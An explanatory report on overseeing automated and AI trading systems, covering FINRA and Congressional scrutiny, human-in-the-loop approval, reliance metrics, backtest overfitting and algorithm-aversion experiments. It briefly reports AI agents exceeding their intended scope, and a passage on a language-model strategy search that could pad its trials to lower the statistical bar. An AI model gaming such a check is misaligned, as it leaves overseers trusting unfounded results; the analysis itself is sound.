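FINRA's newest report, published on 7 December 2026, goes further in its suggestions. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, writes that a quarter of member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA warns that agents that complete tasks with "minimal or no human validation" can exceed their intended scope and compound errors. Its suggestions include keeping detailed activity logs, establishing clear authority to shut an agent down, and keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems. An agent without access to the trading system could still draft a proposal, but a person or a separate program would have to submit it.

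Members of Congress have asked the SEC about agents that do have this access, after retail brokers began letting customers connect such agents to their accounts. In a letter of 23 June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House members put 13 questions to SEC chairman Paul Atkins. They asked whether the SEC had required or recommended safeguards such as funding limits, order-size limits, transaction logs and trade approval procedures, and whether a customer's decision to use an outside agent reduces any of the broker's duties, including supervision and acting in the customer's best interest. They also asked what liability AI developers bear, and when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser.

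According to the letter, brokers state in their disclosures that they do not control, supervise, monitor or audit these agents. The developers have operated largely outside securities regulation. If both positions hold, the customer who approved a trade, or who told the agent not to ask, may bear the loss alone. The members requested answers by 31 July. The letter changes no rules, and its questions are useful mainly for identifying which duties are in doubt.

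### Regulating the person and the machine together

In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that lawmakers too often respond to a flawed algorithm by adding a person to the decision. Lawmakers reason that machines are better at some things and people at others, so a combination should have the strengths of both. The paper calls this the "MABA-MABA trap", after the lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" that engineers once used to divide up work. But a combination can also have weaknesses that neither has alone. An operator who would have noticed a bad trade unaided may miss it after reading a confident recommendation, and the program's designers may build weaker safeguards because they expect the operator to catch mistakes.

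They therefore want the law to regulate the whole system, starting with what the person is there to do. A person might be there to correct errors, slow the process down, take over in an emergency or be accountable for the result. These roles need different designs. An operator who is supposed to correct errors needs time and information that doesn't come from the program. One whose job is to slow trading down could do it with less information, but would be useless in a market where every delay costs money. A rule that only requires human approval doesn't settle which of these roles the firm has to make possible.

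RTS 6 already follows much of this approach. It combines approval of the algorithm with testing, limits, independent monitoring and a stop function, so the firm doesn't depend on one person noticing every mistake. But it contains little about the approval screen. A firm could comply with every limit while giving an operator six seconds to review each proposal, or using software that selects the explanations most likely to win approval.

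An operator in that position may take the blame for trades they had no real chance to assess. Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone" because a person near an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. When a bank's automated trades go wrong, the regulator may fine the bank, and the bank may discipline the trader whose name is in the approval log. A private investor has no employer to share the loss and probably knows less about the software than the broker or developer does.

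Blame can also distort the operator's decisions. Suppose a proposed trade has a 60% chance of gaining €100 and a 40% chance of losing €100, so it is worth €20 to the firm on average. If the firm punishes a loss twice as heavily as it rewards a gain of the same size, the operator will count the trade as 60 − 80 = −20 and reject it. An operator who has to justify every override but faces no consequences for following the program will instead approve bad trades.

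There is still a good case for requiring somebody to sign. A program can't lose its job or explain itself to a regulator, and a company can treat fines as a cost of doing business. When a developer, a broker and several departments contribute to a decision, each can plausibly blame another. A named person who must answer for the decision has a reason to ask questions beforehand, and investigators know whom to ask afterwards. Regulation of the whole system can still include this requirement, since Crootof, Kaminski and Price recognise accountability as one of the human's roles.

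The argument is strongest for people who can refuse. Someone who authorises a strategy can spend weeks reading test results, demand changes to the limits and delay the launch, while someone who approves 200 proposals at the opening of the market can do none of this. British rules put personal accountability closer to the first kind of decision by treating approval of a trading algorithm's deployment as a certified function, so the firm has to check at least once a year that the person responsible is fit to perform it. A desk that also wants signatures on individual trades could require them only for the few large or unusual trades that an operator has time to investigate. It could also protect operators from being penalised for rejecting a trade that would have made money.

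## How to tell whether an operator's trust is justified

If a desk knew which of 100 proposals were good and which were bad, it could judge its operators with a simple table. Here are the decisions of two imaginary operators, A and B, on the same 60 good and 40 bad proposals:

| | Good proposals | Bad proposals |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 55 | 15 |
| A rejects | 5 | 25 |
| B accepts | 42 | 28 |
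| B rejects | 18 | 12 |

Operators A and B each approve 70 of 100 proposals. But A accepts 92% of the good ones and 38% of the bad ones, while B accepts 70% of each, which is no better than choosing at random. If the program got worse and only 30 of the next 100 proposals were good, A would approve about 54 of them and B would still approve 70. An operator whose trust is justified should rely less on the program when it gets worse, and only A would do so.

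An operator's approval rate doesn't show whether their trust is justified, because it measures only how often they agree with the program. Researchers call this rate the agreement fraction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reports that 8 of the 22 experiments it reviewed used this measure, and points out that it doesn't show whether people were right to agree.

### Why the table is hard to fill in

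A good trade is one with a positive expected profit, after costs, given what was known at the time. The desk sees only the result, not the expected profit. Suppose that 50 proposals are good, each with a 55% chance of making money, and 50 are bad, each with a 45% chance, and that gains and losses are of equal size. An operator who accepts every good proposal and rejects every bad one has made no mistakes. Yet 22 or 23 of the accepted trades will typically lose money, and about as many of the rejected ones would have made money. Judged by results, this operator is right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for one who tosses a coin.

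A rejected trade has no result unless the desk logs it and works out what it would have earned. To do this, the desk needs the price at the time of the decision and a rule, fixed in advance, for when the position would have been closed. It also has to assume that the order would have filled without moving the price. This calculation is a small backtest, and *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) warns that the same strategy can have materially different Sharpe ratios in different backtesting programs. The desk should therefore put accepted and rejected trades through the same simulation, because comparing real results with simulated ones would mix the effects of the operator's judgement with the simulation's errors.

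### Accepted, rejected and planted proposals

Comparing the average result of the accepted proposals with the average of all proposals shows whether the operator picks better trades than the program does on its own. It doesn't show whether the rejections made money. Suppose 60 accepted trades gain €25 each on average and 40 rejected ones would have gained €10 each. The accepted trades beat the €19 average for all 100, so the operator picks well. But accepting everything would have earned €1,900 instead of €1,500, so the rejections cost €400, unless they freed money for something better or avoided risks and that was worth more than €400 to the desk.

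A direct test is to check how the rejected trades would have turned out, because a rejection helps when the trade would have lost money. But rejections are often few, and one of them can outweigh the rest. An operator whose main job is to stop disasters may turn down 100 trades that would have gained €50 each and one that would have lost €20,000. Until the losing trade is proposed, the record shows only missed profits. A desk with such an operator has to consider the size of the losses avoided, and may wait years for one.

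A quicker test is to plant proposals that are wrong by design, for example with a quantity ten times too large or a price from the day before. The correct decision is always to reject them, so the desk doesn't have to wait for a trading result. Its software blocks these orders from the market whatever the operator decides. If the operator catches 18 of 20, the detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%. The desk also has to count how many good proposals the operator rejects, since someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

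This test measures whether operators read what they approve. It is a poor measure of how well they judge markets, since a desk can plant a wrong quantity but can't plant a trade that is bad because prices are about to fall.

### What the operator thought first

An operator who approves a purchase may have weighed the proposal or may have wanted to buy anyway. To tell these apart, most experiments ask people for their own decision first, then show the advice and let them change their minds. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the cases in which either the person or the advice was right into four outcomes:

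| First decision | Advice | Person changes it | Person keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correct AI reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the upper row in which the person changed the decision. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in the lower row in which the person kept the decision.

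Suppose an operator's first decision is wrong and the program is right in 30 cases, and the operator switches in 24 of them. In another 20 cases the operator is right and the program is wrong, and the operator keeps the first decision in 8. Relative AI reliance is 80% and relative self-reliance is 40%. An operator who switched in 70% of all disagreements, regardless of which decision was right, would score 70% and 30%, which add up to 100%. This operator's scores add up to 120%, so the operator has some ability to tell good advice from bad but tends to switch too often.

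On a trading desk, the method requires operators to form a view before seeing the program's proposal, which takes time and removes much of the convenience of having a program. A desk could use the method on a random tenth of proposals. But it would still have to judge from the results of the trades whether the operator or the program was right, and luck in those results moves the sum back towards 100%.

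Other measures are based on amounts of money or numbers of correct decisions instead of these categories. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes studies that compare the joint result of person and AI with the person's result alone. For an approval step, comparing the joint result with the program's result alone is more useful, because an operator can do far better with the program than without it and still make the program's results worse.

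Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, add up the reward a team loses by not following the best opinion each time. With the Norwegian power bids, a planner who sent the curves on 2 July 2017 would have lost €69 compared with the fixed volumes, and one who sent fixed volumes two days later would have lost €1, for a total of €70. Counting wrong choices instead would treat the two days alike. Because the best choice is known only afterwards, the measure includes losses from bad luck as well as from misplaced trust. Henrique and Santos also treat reliance as a stand-in for trust.

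### How many trades it takes

Suppose a desk wants to know whether a system's trades succeed more than half the time. It uses a two-sided test at the 5% level, which wrongly finds a difference in 5% of cases where there is none, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the true success rate is *p*, the number of trades it needs is approximately

*n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²*

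For a success rate of 55%, *n* is about 780 trades, or a little over three years at one trade per trading day. For 60%, *n* is about 190, and for 52%, it is about 4,900.

After 50 trades, the standard error of the success rate is about 7 percentage points. A system with no skill will usually score between 36% and 64%, and it will be right on more than half of its trades 44% of the time. A system with a true success rate of 55% will often be right on fewer than half of its first 50 trades.

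Making more trades each day adds less evidence than it seems to, because trades made on the same day tend to succeed or fail together. If a system makes 20 trades a day and the correlation between any two of that day's results is 0.2, they provide about as much information as 4 independent trades. Collecting the equivalent of 780 independent trades then takes about nine months instead of eight weeks.

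Even a proven success rate of 55% doesn't guarantee a profit, because the average loss may be larger than the average gain. The Sharpe ratio accounts for the size of returns, but it is no quicker to measure. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) gives a formula for the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio, which is roughly 1/√*y* when the ratio is estimated from *y* years of returns. The same test as before would therefore need about eight years of returns to distinguish a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, which many funds would be glad to have, from one with no skill.

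### The best of many backtests

A backtest supplies years of results in minutes, which makes it easy to try many strategies and keep the one that did best. Some of that strategy's success will be luck. If ten independent strategies have no skill, the best of them has an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1.5 over one year. (Bailey and colleagues' approximation gives 1.57, slightly too high for so few strategies.) The chance that at least one of the ten will exceed 1 is 82%.

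More years of data reduce the effect. Bailey and colleagues calculate that someone with five years of data should try no more than 45 independent versions of a strategy, because with that many, the best can be expected to reach a Sharpe ratio of 1 by luck. Keeping back some data for a final test doesn't fully solve the problem, because a researcher who tries 20 strategies on that data and reports the one that passed has selected for luck again.

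Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for this selection. It starts from the Sharpe ratio that the best of *N* strategies without skill would be expected to show:

*SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))]*

Here *V* is the variance of the Sharpe ratio estimates, *γ* is about 0.577, *e* is about 2.718 and Φ⁻¹ gives the point on the normal curve below which a stated share of results falls. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) gives the next step, in which *SR* is the observed Sharpe ratio per period and *T* is the number of returns:

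*DSR = Φ((SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃ × SR + (γ₄ − 1)/4 × SR²))*

The denominator adjusts for lopsided returns (*γ₃*) and extreme ones (*γ₄*), so a strategy that makes many small gains and an occasional huge loss scores lower. A deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.5 means the strategy did exactly as well as we would expect the luckiest of *N* worthless strategies to do. Researchers often require at least 0.95.

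For a strategy with normally distributed daily returns and an annual Sharpe ratio of 2 in a one-year backtest, the result depends heavily on how many others were tried:

| Strategies tried | Sharpe ratio expected from luck | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 0.30 |

An operator looking at the program's three best strategies sees the same impressive figure whether the program tried a few strategies or many. The program should therefore display the number it tried next to the backtest results.

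*From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) tested 901 versions of pairs trading, which bets that the gap between two related prices will return to normal, on PepsiCo and Coca-Cola shares. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 0.28. Its deflated Sharpe ratio, which corrects for the number of versions tried, was 0.423, meaning it did slightly worse than the expected best result from 901 strategies with no skill.

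The weak point is the number of trials, *N*, because people rarely record everything they try and the trials are seldom independent. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, the researchers kept a ledger, which held 545 trials when they evaluated their planned strategies over 139 days. That count put the bar for one strategy at a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4 per year, and none of the strategies came near it. Most of the ledger's other entries were not Sharpe ratios, so the count involves judgement.

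Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, measured how much the trials overlap when language models invent and backtest trading strategies. The 100 or so trials in a search behaved like only 6 to 8 independent ones. Counting every near-copy as a separate trial can therefore make the correction for multiple trials too harsh, because the best of 100 independent strategies without skill would have a one-year Sharpe ratio of about 2.5, compared with about 1.4 for the best of seven.

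Gençay ran 53 such searches. In 37 of them, a strategy had to beat a threshold that changed as the search went on, and 36 of those ended with no certifiable discovery. The 16 searches without the threshold all reported a strategy, so an operator using one would always have had something to approve. Tests on later data showed no reliable profit in any group, with or without the threshold.

A program can also learn to lower the bar a strategy must pass. The bar rises with the number of trials but falls when their scores are closer together. Adding one average strategy to 100 others reduces the spread of scores by about 0.5% and raises the factor for the number of trials by only about 0.1%, so the bar falls. A search could therefore pad its record with mediocre near-copies until the strategy it has selected passes. Gençay suggests setting a minimum for the spread or never letting the bar fall.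 Never letting the bar fall works better against padding but makes the test stricter.

### Two weeks of satisfactory trades

The guide to Alpha Oracle, the open-source system with the pending Apple order, describes when the owner can stop approving trades. Its page *Trade Approvals* suggests moving to a more autonomous mode after at least two weeks of approved trades with satisfactory results, once the approval rate is above 70% and the owner feels confident in the system. Another page, *Autonomy Modes*, says that one purpose of manual approval is to "build trust before going autonomous".

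Two weeks have ten trading days, so at five trades a day the owner would have 50 results and a standard error of 7 percentage points. That is far too few results to tell skill from luck. Someone who started in a good fortnight would conclude that the system works.

The approval rate adds almost no evidence that an operator's trust is justified. Operators A and B both reach 70%, and an owner who approves everything unread would satisfy the condition most easily. A high rate may mean that the system is good, that the owner has stopped checking, or that the owner and the system share the same mistaken view of the market. The guide nevertheless advises owners who approve more than 90% of orders to consider autonomy, although it also calls 50–70% a reasonable rate because rejecting orders "shows critical thinking".

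While the owner approves trades, the account's results come only from the approved ones, but in autonomous mode the system will also make the trades that the owner would have rejected. Of the 70 proposals that A accepts, 79% are good, compared with 60% of all proposals. The better the owner is at rejecting bad trades, the more the account's results overstate what the system can do alone. The owner should look at the results of all proposals, including the rejected ones.

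According to Alpha Oracle's *Full Autonomous Mode*, the software enforces several conditions before it executes orders of up to $10,000 without approval. The owner must spend at least 30 days approving trades, with a Sharpe ratio of at least 0.5 and a largest fall from a peak of no more than 10%. The conditions do not include an approval rate.

These conditions are more objective but still weak. With 30 days of data, the standard error of the annual Sharpe ratio is about 3.5, so a strategy with no skill would reach a ratio of 0.5 about 44% of the time, and one with a true ratio of 1 would do so about 56% of the time. The loss limit will exclude some reckless systems, but a system without skill can stay within it by trading small amounts. Full autonomy requires another 90 days, after which a strategy with no skill would still have about a 40% chance of passing the Sharpe test.

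The owner's main protection is the limits that stay in force, such as the 5% cap on each position and the halt after a 3% loss in a day. The owner can also return to manual approval at any time. A desk that can't wait three years for proof needs similar safeguards, and it should keep the amounts small enough that it can afford the losses if its trust turns out to be misplaced.

### Algo wheels

Asset managers face a version of this problem when they choose among brokers' execution algorithms. Many use an algo wheel, a program that assigns each order to a broker's algorithm by preset rules, often with some randomness. Eric Stockland of BMO Capital Markets, quoted in Markets Media's *As the Algo Wheel Turns*, says that traders remember bad experiences more vividly than good ones and may come to believe that a broker is bad at trading small-company stocks.

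Traders' choices also make brokers' results hard to compare. Suppose a trader has 100 easy orders and 100 hard ones, and sends most of the easy ones to broker A and most of the hard ones to broker B. Costs are in basis points, or hundredths of a percent of the order's value.

| | Cost, easy orders | Cost, hard orders | Average, trader's choice (80/20 split) | Average, random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
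| Broker A | 4 | 14 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Broker B | 3 | 12 | 10.2 | 7.5 |

Broker B is cheaper for both kinds of order, but broker A looks much cheaper overall because it received 80 of the easy orders and only 20 of the hard ones. Random assignment gives each broker about the same mix, so any remaining difference comes from the brokers or from chance. It also balances factors that nobody recorded, such as a trader's hunch that an order will be difficult.

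Small firms still have trouble ruling out chance. In Pugh's *Wheels on fire*, Daniel Shepherd of BTON Financial says that a manager's data may not be statistically meaningful unless the manager is extremely large. Shepherd sells a wheel that pools data from many customers, but the arithmetic supports his point. Stockland describes wheels with five slots, where four brokers get one slot each and five brokers on trial share the fifth. If the slots are equal, each broker on trial gets 4% of the orders, or 40 out of 1,000.

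Sorting orders by size and difficulty before assigning them makes the comparison more precise. T. Rowe Price's Mehmet Kinak says better sorting also lets the firm direct orders to specific wheels with less randomness. This may improve execution, but if a wheel sends nearly every order to the current favourite, traders will learn little about the others. Wheels also remove discretion that is sometimes valuable, so Stockland recommends them mainly for repetitive orders.

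A desk could test its approval step in the same way. Software would randomly send some of the small proposals that pass every limit to the operator and trade the rest immediately. The desk would then have real results for some trades the operator would have rejected, and neither group would contain more of the difficult trades. Detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 55% would take about 1,560 trades in each group, so only a busy desk could run this test by counting successes.

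### Measuring trust while the system runs

These measures need long records, but a desk would like to know today whether an operator trusts a system too much. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that tries to measure this during use. It scores the person's trust and the system's trustworthiness, both from 0 to 1, and subtracts the second from the first. If the gap exceeds a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, the chatbot warns that the person trusts it too much or too little.

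The trust score comes mostly from whether the person accepts the chatbot's answers, and partly from ratings. The trustworthiness score comes from an observer, who sometimes secretly made the answers worse and then recorded how serious the fault was. Fifteen people, none of whom traded, used the chatbot for hiring, corporate finance or legal tasks, with five people for each, producing 144 recorded steps.

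On 25 occasions the observers made the system worse, and on 16 of these the trust score did not change. People may have missed the faults, or the score may have been too crude to reflect their doubts. Warnings for excessive trust also had little effect. When one appeared on its own, the score stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps.

The chatbot's starting score also led it to classify all 15 participants as trusting it too little before they had used it. Every session began with a trustworthiness score of 0.925, the underlying model's result on a general knowledge test, while participants' trust scores began at 0.658 on average. A trading desk would make the same mistake if it used a strategy's backtest as the starting score, and that score would probably be inflated because strategies are selected for good backtests.

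The test shows how such a system can fail, but it can't establish how well people's trust follows performance because it had so few participants and relied on scores assigned by observers. To fix this, Ding and colleagues propose letting people choose among options whose quality is independently known, which would suit trading. If a list contained two purchases identical except for their fees, picking the more expensive one would be the operator's mistake, whatever happened to the asset's price.

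### Whether matching trust to performance is the right goal

Trust calibration is the effort to match people's trust in a system to its trustworthiness. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that researchers apply it far too widely. They say it assumes that somebody can tell which outputs are correct, that the standard for judging them stays the same, and that the goals and alternatives are already settled. These assumptions suit what decision theorists call small worlds, where the possible states and consequences can be listed. In large worlds, some states or consequences are unknown or unknowable.

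All three assumptions can fail in trading. Nobody can say for certain that a losing trade was a mistake. An investor who sees ambitious proposals every day may become more willing to take risks, and so judge the program by a different standard. And an investor prompted to approve a purchase of 15 Apple shares isn't prompted to consider whether to buy shares at all. An operator could rely on such a program exactly as much as they should and still pursue the wrong goal.

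The best reply is that trust calibration needs a more exact definition. Benk and Sokol cite Guo and colleagues, who use statistical decision theory to compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information and known preferences, so that luck doesn't affect the assessment. In the wind-farm example with a 20% risk of a shutdown, an operator who wants the highest average profit but sells only half the output has made a mistake, even if the turbines stop that day and selling less turns out better.

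Benk and Sokol answer that the calculation works only because somebody has already defined the problem. In the example, the payoffs, the two bids and the 20% are all given. If the operator sold half because the site had reported trouble with the turbines, the calculation would wrongly count that as a mistake.

The reply is still convincing for daily power bids and order execution. The rules for settling a bid are known, the alternatives are few, and the same kind of decision comes up hundreds of times. A desk can therefore estimate how often a system is right without knowing whether any single trade was correct, as long as the market doesn't change too much in the meantime. The criticism applies much more strongly to a private investor who picks one of three portfolios for the next ten years. That investor decides once, may not know what the money will be for, and will get a single result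 that could have come from a good choice or from luck.

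## Whether choice and control make people trust an algorithm

Several experiments have found that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its output. There is less evidence that choosing among algorithms has the same effect, and correcting an algorithm's mistakes may make people trust it less. Nearly all these experiments tested a single algorithm, so they can't show whether control helps people tell a good algorithm from a bad one.

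To see the difference, suppose an experiment gives some participants a good algorithm and others a bad one, with or without control over it. Here are two imaginary results:

| | Use the good algorithm | Use the bad algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Without control | 50% | 30% |
| With control, result A | 70% | 50% |
| With control, result B | 70% | 20% |

In result A, control makes people rely more on both algorithms, and the gap between the two stays at 20 percentage points. In result B, the gap grows to 50 points, so people's trust better matches the algorithms' quality. An experiment that tested only the good algorithm would find reliance rising from 50% to 70% in either case.

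### The freedom to make small changes

The best-known evidence comes from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016). In the first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a standardised maths test, using nine facts about each student. A statistical model made its own forecasts from the same facts. The researchers told participants that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and paid participants a bonus of up to $5 for accurate forecasts.

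Before starting, participants in three of the four groups chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus. In one group, people who chose the model had to accept its forecasts unchanged. In another, they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and in the third they could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount. A second experiment, with 816 people recruited online, tested tighter limits on these changes.

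| Experiment | Permitted changes | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 32% | – |
| First | 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% | 5.3 percentiles |
| First | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 4.7 percentiles |
| Second | None | 47% | – |
| Second | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 percentiles |
| Second | Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 percentiles |
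| Second | Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 percentiles |

In both experiments, people who could change the model's forecasts produced more accurate forecasts and earned larger bonuses than people who could not. They did better because more of them used the model, not because they were better forecasters. The remaining group in the first experiment saw all of the model's forecasts and could change them freely. They moved the forecasts further, by 8.2 percentiles on average, but avoided very large errors.

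Greater use of the model improved accuracy only because the model forecast better than the people did. Suppose people's own forecasts are off by 25 percentiles on average and the model's by 17.5. If the share of people using the model rises from 32% to 76%, and nobody adjusts the model's forecasts, the average error falls from 22.6 to 19.3 percentiles. If the model were off by 30 percentiles, the same rise in use would increase the average error from 26.6 to 28.8. Participants might have avoided such a model, since they knew the model's average error, but the experiments did not test this.

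In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues replaced the model's forecasts with those of an earlier participant who was not an expert. People again preferred forecasts they could modify. Control can therefore make people more willing to use a source they have little reason to think is good.

The choice in the first two experiments came before participants had seen any of the model's forecasts, so it resembles approving a strategy more than approving a trade. In a third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts under an assigned method, learned how well they had done, and only then chose a method for ten more. Those who had been free to modify the model's forecasts were more satisfied, more likely to believe that the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose it again. This belief was correct, but everyone had used the same model, so the difference in belief came from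 having control over the model rather than from its quality.

A trading desk could copy the tightest limit by letting operators change the size of each proposed trade by up to 2%. Operators might accept more proposals, but they could barely correct a serious mistake. If the program proposed 150 shares when it should have proposed 15, an operator could reduce the order only to 147. Operators also need to be able to reject a proposal to catch such errors. Participants who had chosen the model did not have that option when they could change its forecasts by only 2 percentiles.

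### Newer replications

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with a different task and asked whether understanding a model could replace control over it. They had 280 people predict a bicycle rental scheme's hourly rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day. Rentals averaged 190 an hour, and the model was off by about 80. Some participants had to accept or refuse the model's forecasts as they were, some could change them by up to 50 bicycles, and some could change them freely.

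Half the groups also had transparency: participants saw how the model worked, with one graph for each of its six inputs. The model added up the six effects, so participants could see, for example, how much a higher temperature raised the forecast.

People were again significantly more likely to use the model when they could make changes. Seeing how it worked increased use only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect, but it gives little support to the idea that traders will accept a model just because they can read its formula.

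Of the 68 participants who beat the model, 67 had access to its forecasts. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that seeing the forecasts helped people find and correct the model's errors. Luck could also explain some of the difference, because someone who makes small random changes to a good forecast will sometimes beat it over 20 predictions, which someone starting from nothing will rarely do. The model was equally accurate in every group, so the experiment can't show whether control would have helped people reject a less accurate model.

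Another replication, *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were significantly more willing to use an algorithm if they could change its results by a few percent. The effect has appeared in several tasks, but not every attempt to reproduce it has fully succeeded.

### Choosing how the algorithm works

An operator who picks from an option set chooses among results the program has already computed, but an operator can also choose the model that computes them, such as a neural network or a quantile regression forest. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) tested this kind of choice in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*. They compared outcome control, which is a say in how a model's predictions enter the final decision, as in the student forecasts, with process control, which is a say in how the model is built, including its inputs and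 its training algorithm (the method by which it learns from data).

Choosing the training algorithm made people more willing to use the model, but choosing the inputs did not. Giving people both process and outcome control had no more effect than giving them either one. If the same holds for traders, letting them choose the model would not lead them to accept more proposals when they can already edit them.

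The study recruited participants online through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. The researchers reported difficulty reproducing the earlier findings on outcome control and confirmed them only partly. Their workshop paper, *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, also concludes that involving people in building an algorithm does not always help. Like the adjustment experiments, this work measured whether people would use an algorithm, not whether they could tell good algorithms from bad ones.

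*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), which reviews earlier research on business forecasting, reports that people who can select a forecasting model may be more satisfied and make fewer changes to its forecasts. They are often good at avoiding the worst model, though they don't always choose the best one.

Avoiding the worst model can greatly reduce error. Suppose three models have average errors of 10, 12 and 30. Someone who picks at random will average 17.3. Someone who rules out the worst and picks at random between the other two will average 11, almost as low as always picking the best. But this skill is useful only if the list contains a visibly bad model. It would not help an operator choose among three bids computed from the same mistaken forecast.

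### Correcting the algorithm's mistakes

An operator who rejects a proposal and explains why is giving the program feedback. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found that giving a program feedback lowered users' trust in it, even when the program then improved.

In one experiment, 153 people reviewed 90 photographs in which a program had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves so they could control the mistakes. Some participants corrected the boxes and believed that the program would learn from their corrections. The others only marked each result as right or wrong and did not expect the program to change.

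The experiment also varied the program's accuracy over the three rounds. For some people, accuracy rose from 70% to 80% and then 90%, for others it fell from 90% to 70%, and for the rest it stayed at 80%. Every version made 18 mistakes in total.

People who corrected the boxes trusted the program less and thought it was less accurate, whether it was getting better or worse. Participants noticed the changes in accuracy, but the researchers found no significant effect of these changes on trust. This is a more useful test of trust than the adjustment experiments because the program's accuracy changed over time. It is still imperfect, because someone who judged the program on all 90 photographs had no reason to trust one version more than another, while someone deciding whether to use it next would have good reason to prefer a version that had just reached 90% to one that had just fallen to 70%.

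The researchers think that correcting mistakes makes them easier to remember. Redrawing a box takes more time and effort than approving a correct result. On a trading desk, operators may likewise spend most of their time on the few proposals they reject and come to think that the program makes more mistakes than it does.

In July 2026 the same team published a follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), which reports three experiments. Accuracy was 80% in all three. The first experiment used the photographs again and separated correcting the boxes from believing that the program learned from the corrections, which the earlier study had combined.

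The abstract states that feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but the results of this first experiment are weaker. Among its 107 participants, people who corrected the boxes did not differ significantly in trust or estimated accuracy from people who only marked results, but they formed a more negative view of how the program had changed over time. Believing that the program learned from feedback made no significant difference. The experiment also reused data from two groups in the 2020 study, so it is not an independent replication.

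The other two experiments used short passages from history and computer science textbooks. A program guessed each passage's subject and highlighted the five words that had most influenced its guess. Some participants could replace these words with ones they considered more relevant, a judgment that is partly a matter of opinion. This feedback had no significant effect on trust among 144 people recruited online or among 94 students.

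Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting a plain error draws attention to the program's faults, while changing the words feels more like teaching it how one thinks. The comparison can't establish this because the tasks also differed in other ways. For example, the text program gave reasons for its answers, while the photograph program only drew boxes.

If this is right, the effect on a trading desk would depend on what operators correct. Fixing a wrong quantity resembles correcting a box around a face, while choosing a more cautious bid resembles choosing the relevant words. Feedback of the second kind may avoid the loss of trust, but operators might still think the program is improving when it isn't. In both text experiments, people thought the program had become more accurate over the three rounds, whether or not they gave feedback, although its accuracy had not changed.

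### Experiments with investments

Investors who can choose between a person and an algorithm don't always avoid the algorithm. A laboratory experiment at the University of Mannheim had 114 participants in 12 sessions. In each session, the participant who scored highest on a test of financial knowledge and numeracy became the fund manager. The others decided ten times whether to invest with this manager or with an algorithm, and their choices determined what they earned.

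Each time, the manager and the algorithm made six investments. A bond always paid €3, and a share paid either €5 or €1. The share had a 70% chance of the higher payment in a good state and a 30% chance in a bad one. Nobody knew the state, so both had to infer it from the payments. The algorithm made the best use of this information, but it still picked the less profitable investment fairly often.

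When the fees were equal, 56% of investors first chose the algorithm over the manager. The share fell to 44% around the middle of the experiment and rose to 63% by the end. Investors responded about as strongly to the algorithm's past returns as to the manager's, and they were no quicker to abandon the algorithm than the manager after a bad result. When one of the two charged a lower fee, more than 80% of investors chose it.

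Reliance therefore followed results, but investors gave too much weight to luck, judging a decision by how much it earned rather than by whether it was sensible at the time. The algorithm earned only €0.58 more than the manager per block of six investments. The two chose differently in about two of the six, and each time one earned €2 more than the other. If these differences were independent, the manager would still be ahead after ten blocks in roughly a quarter of sessions, so someone who switched to whoever had earned more would often have switched to the worse investor.

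The alternative to the algorithm was another person, and people may behave differently when the alternative is to decide for themselves. In Filiz's *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, participants predicted 40 times whether a share price would rise or fall. They could use an algorithm that was right 70% of the time, and usually did much worse by themselves. With feedback after every round and money at stake, they became better at judging their own ability, and their aversion to the algorithm fell significantly.

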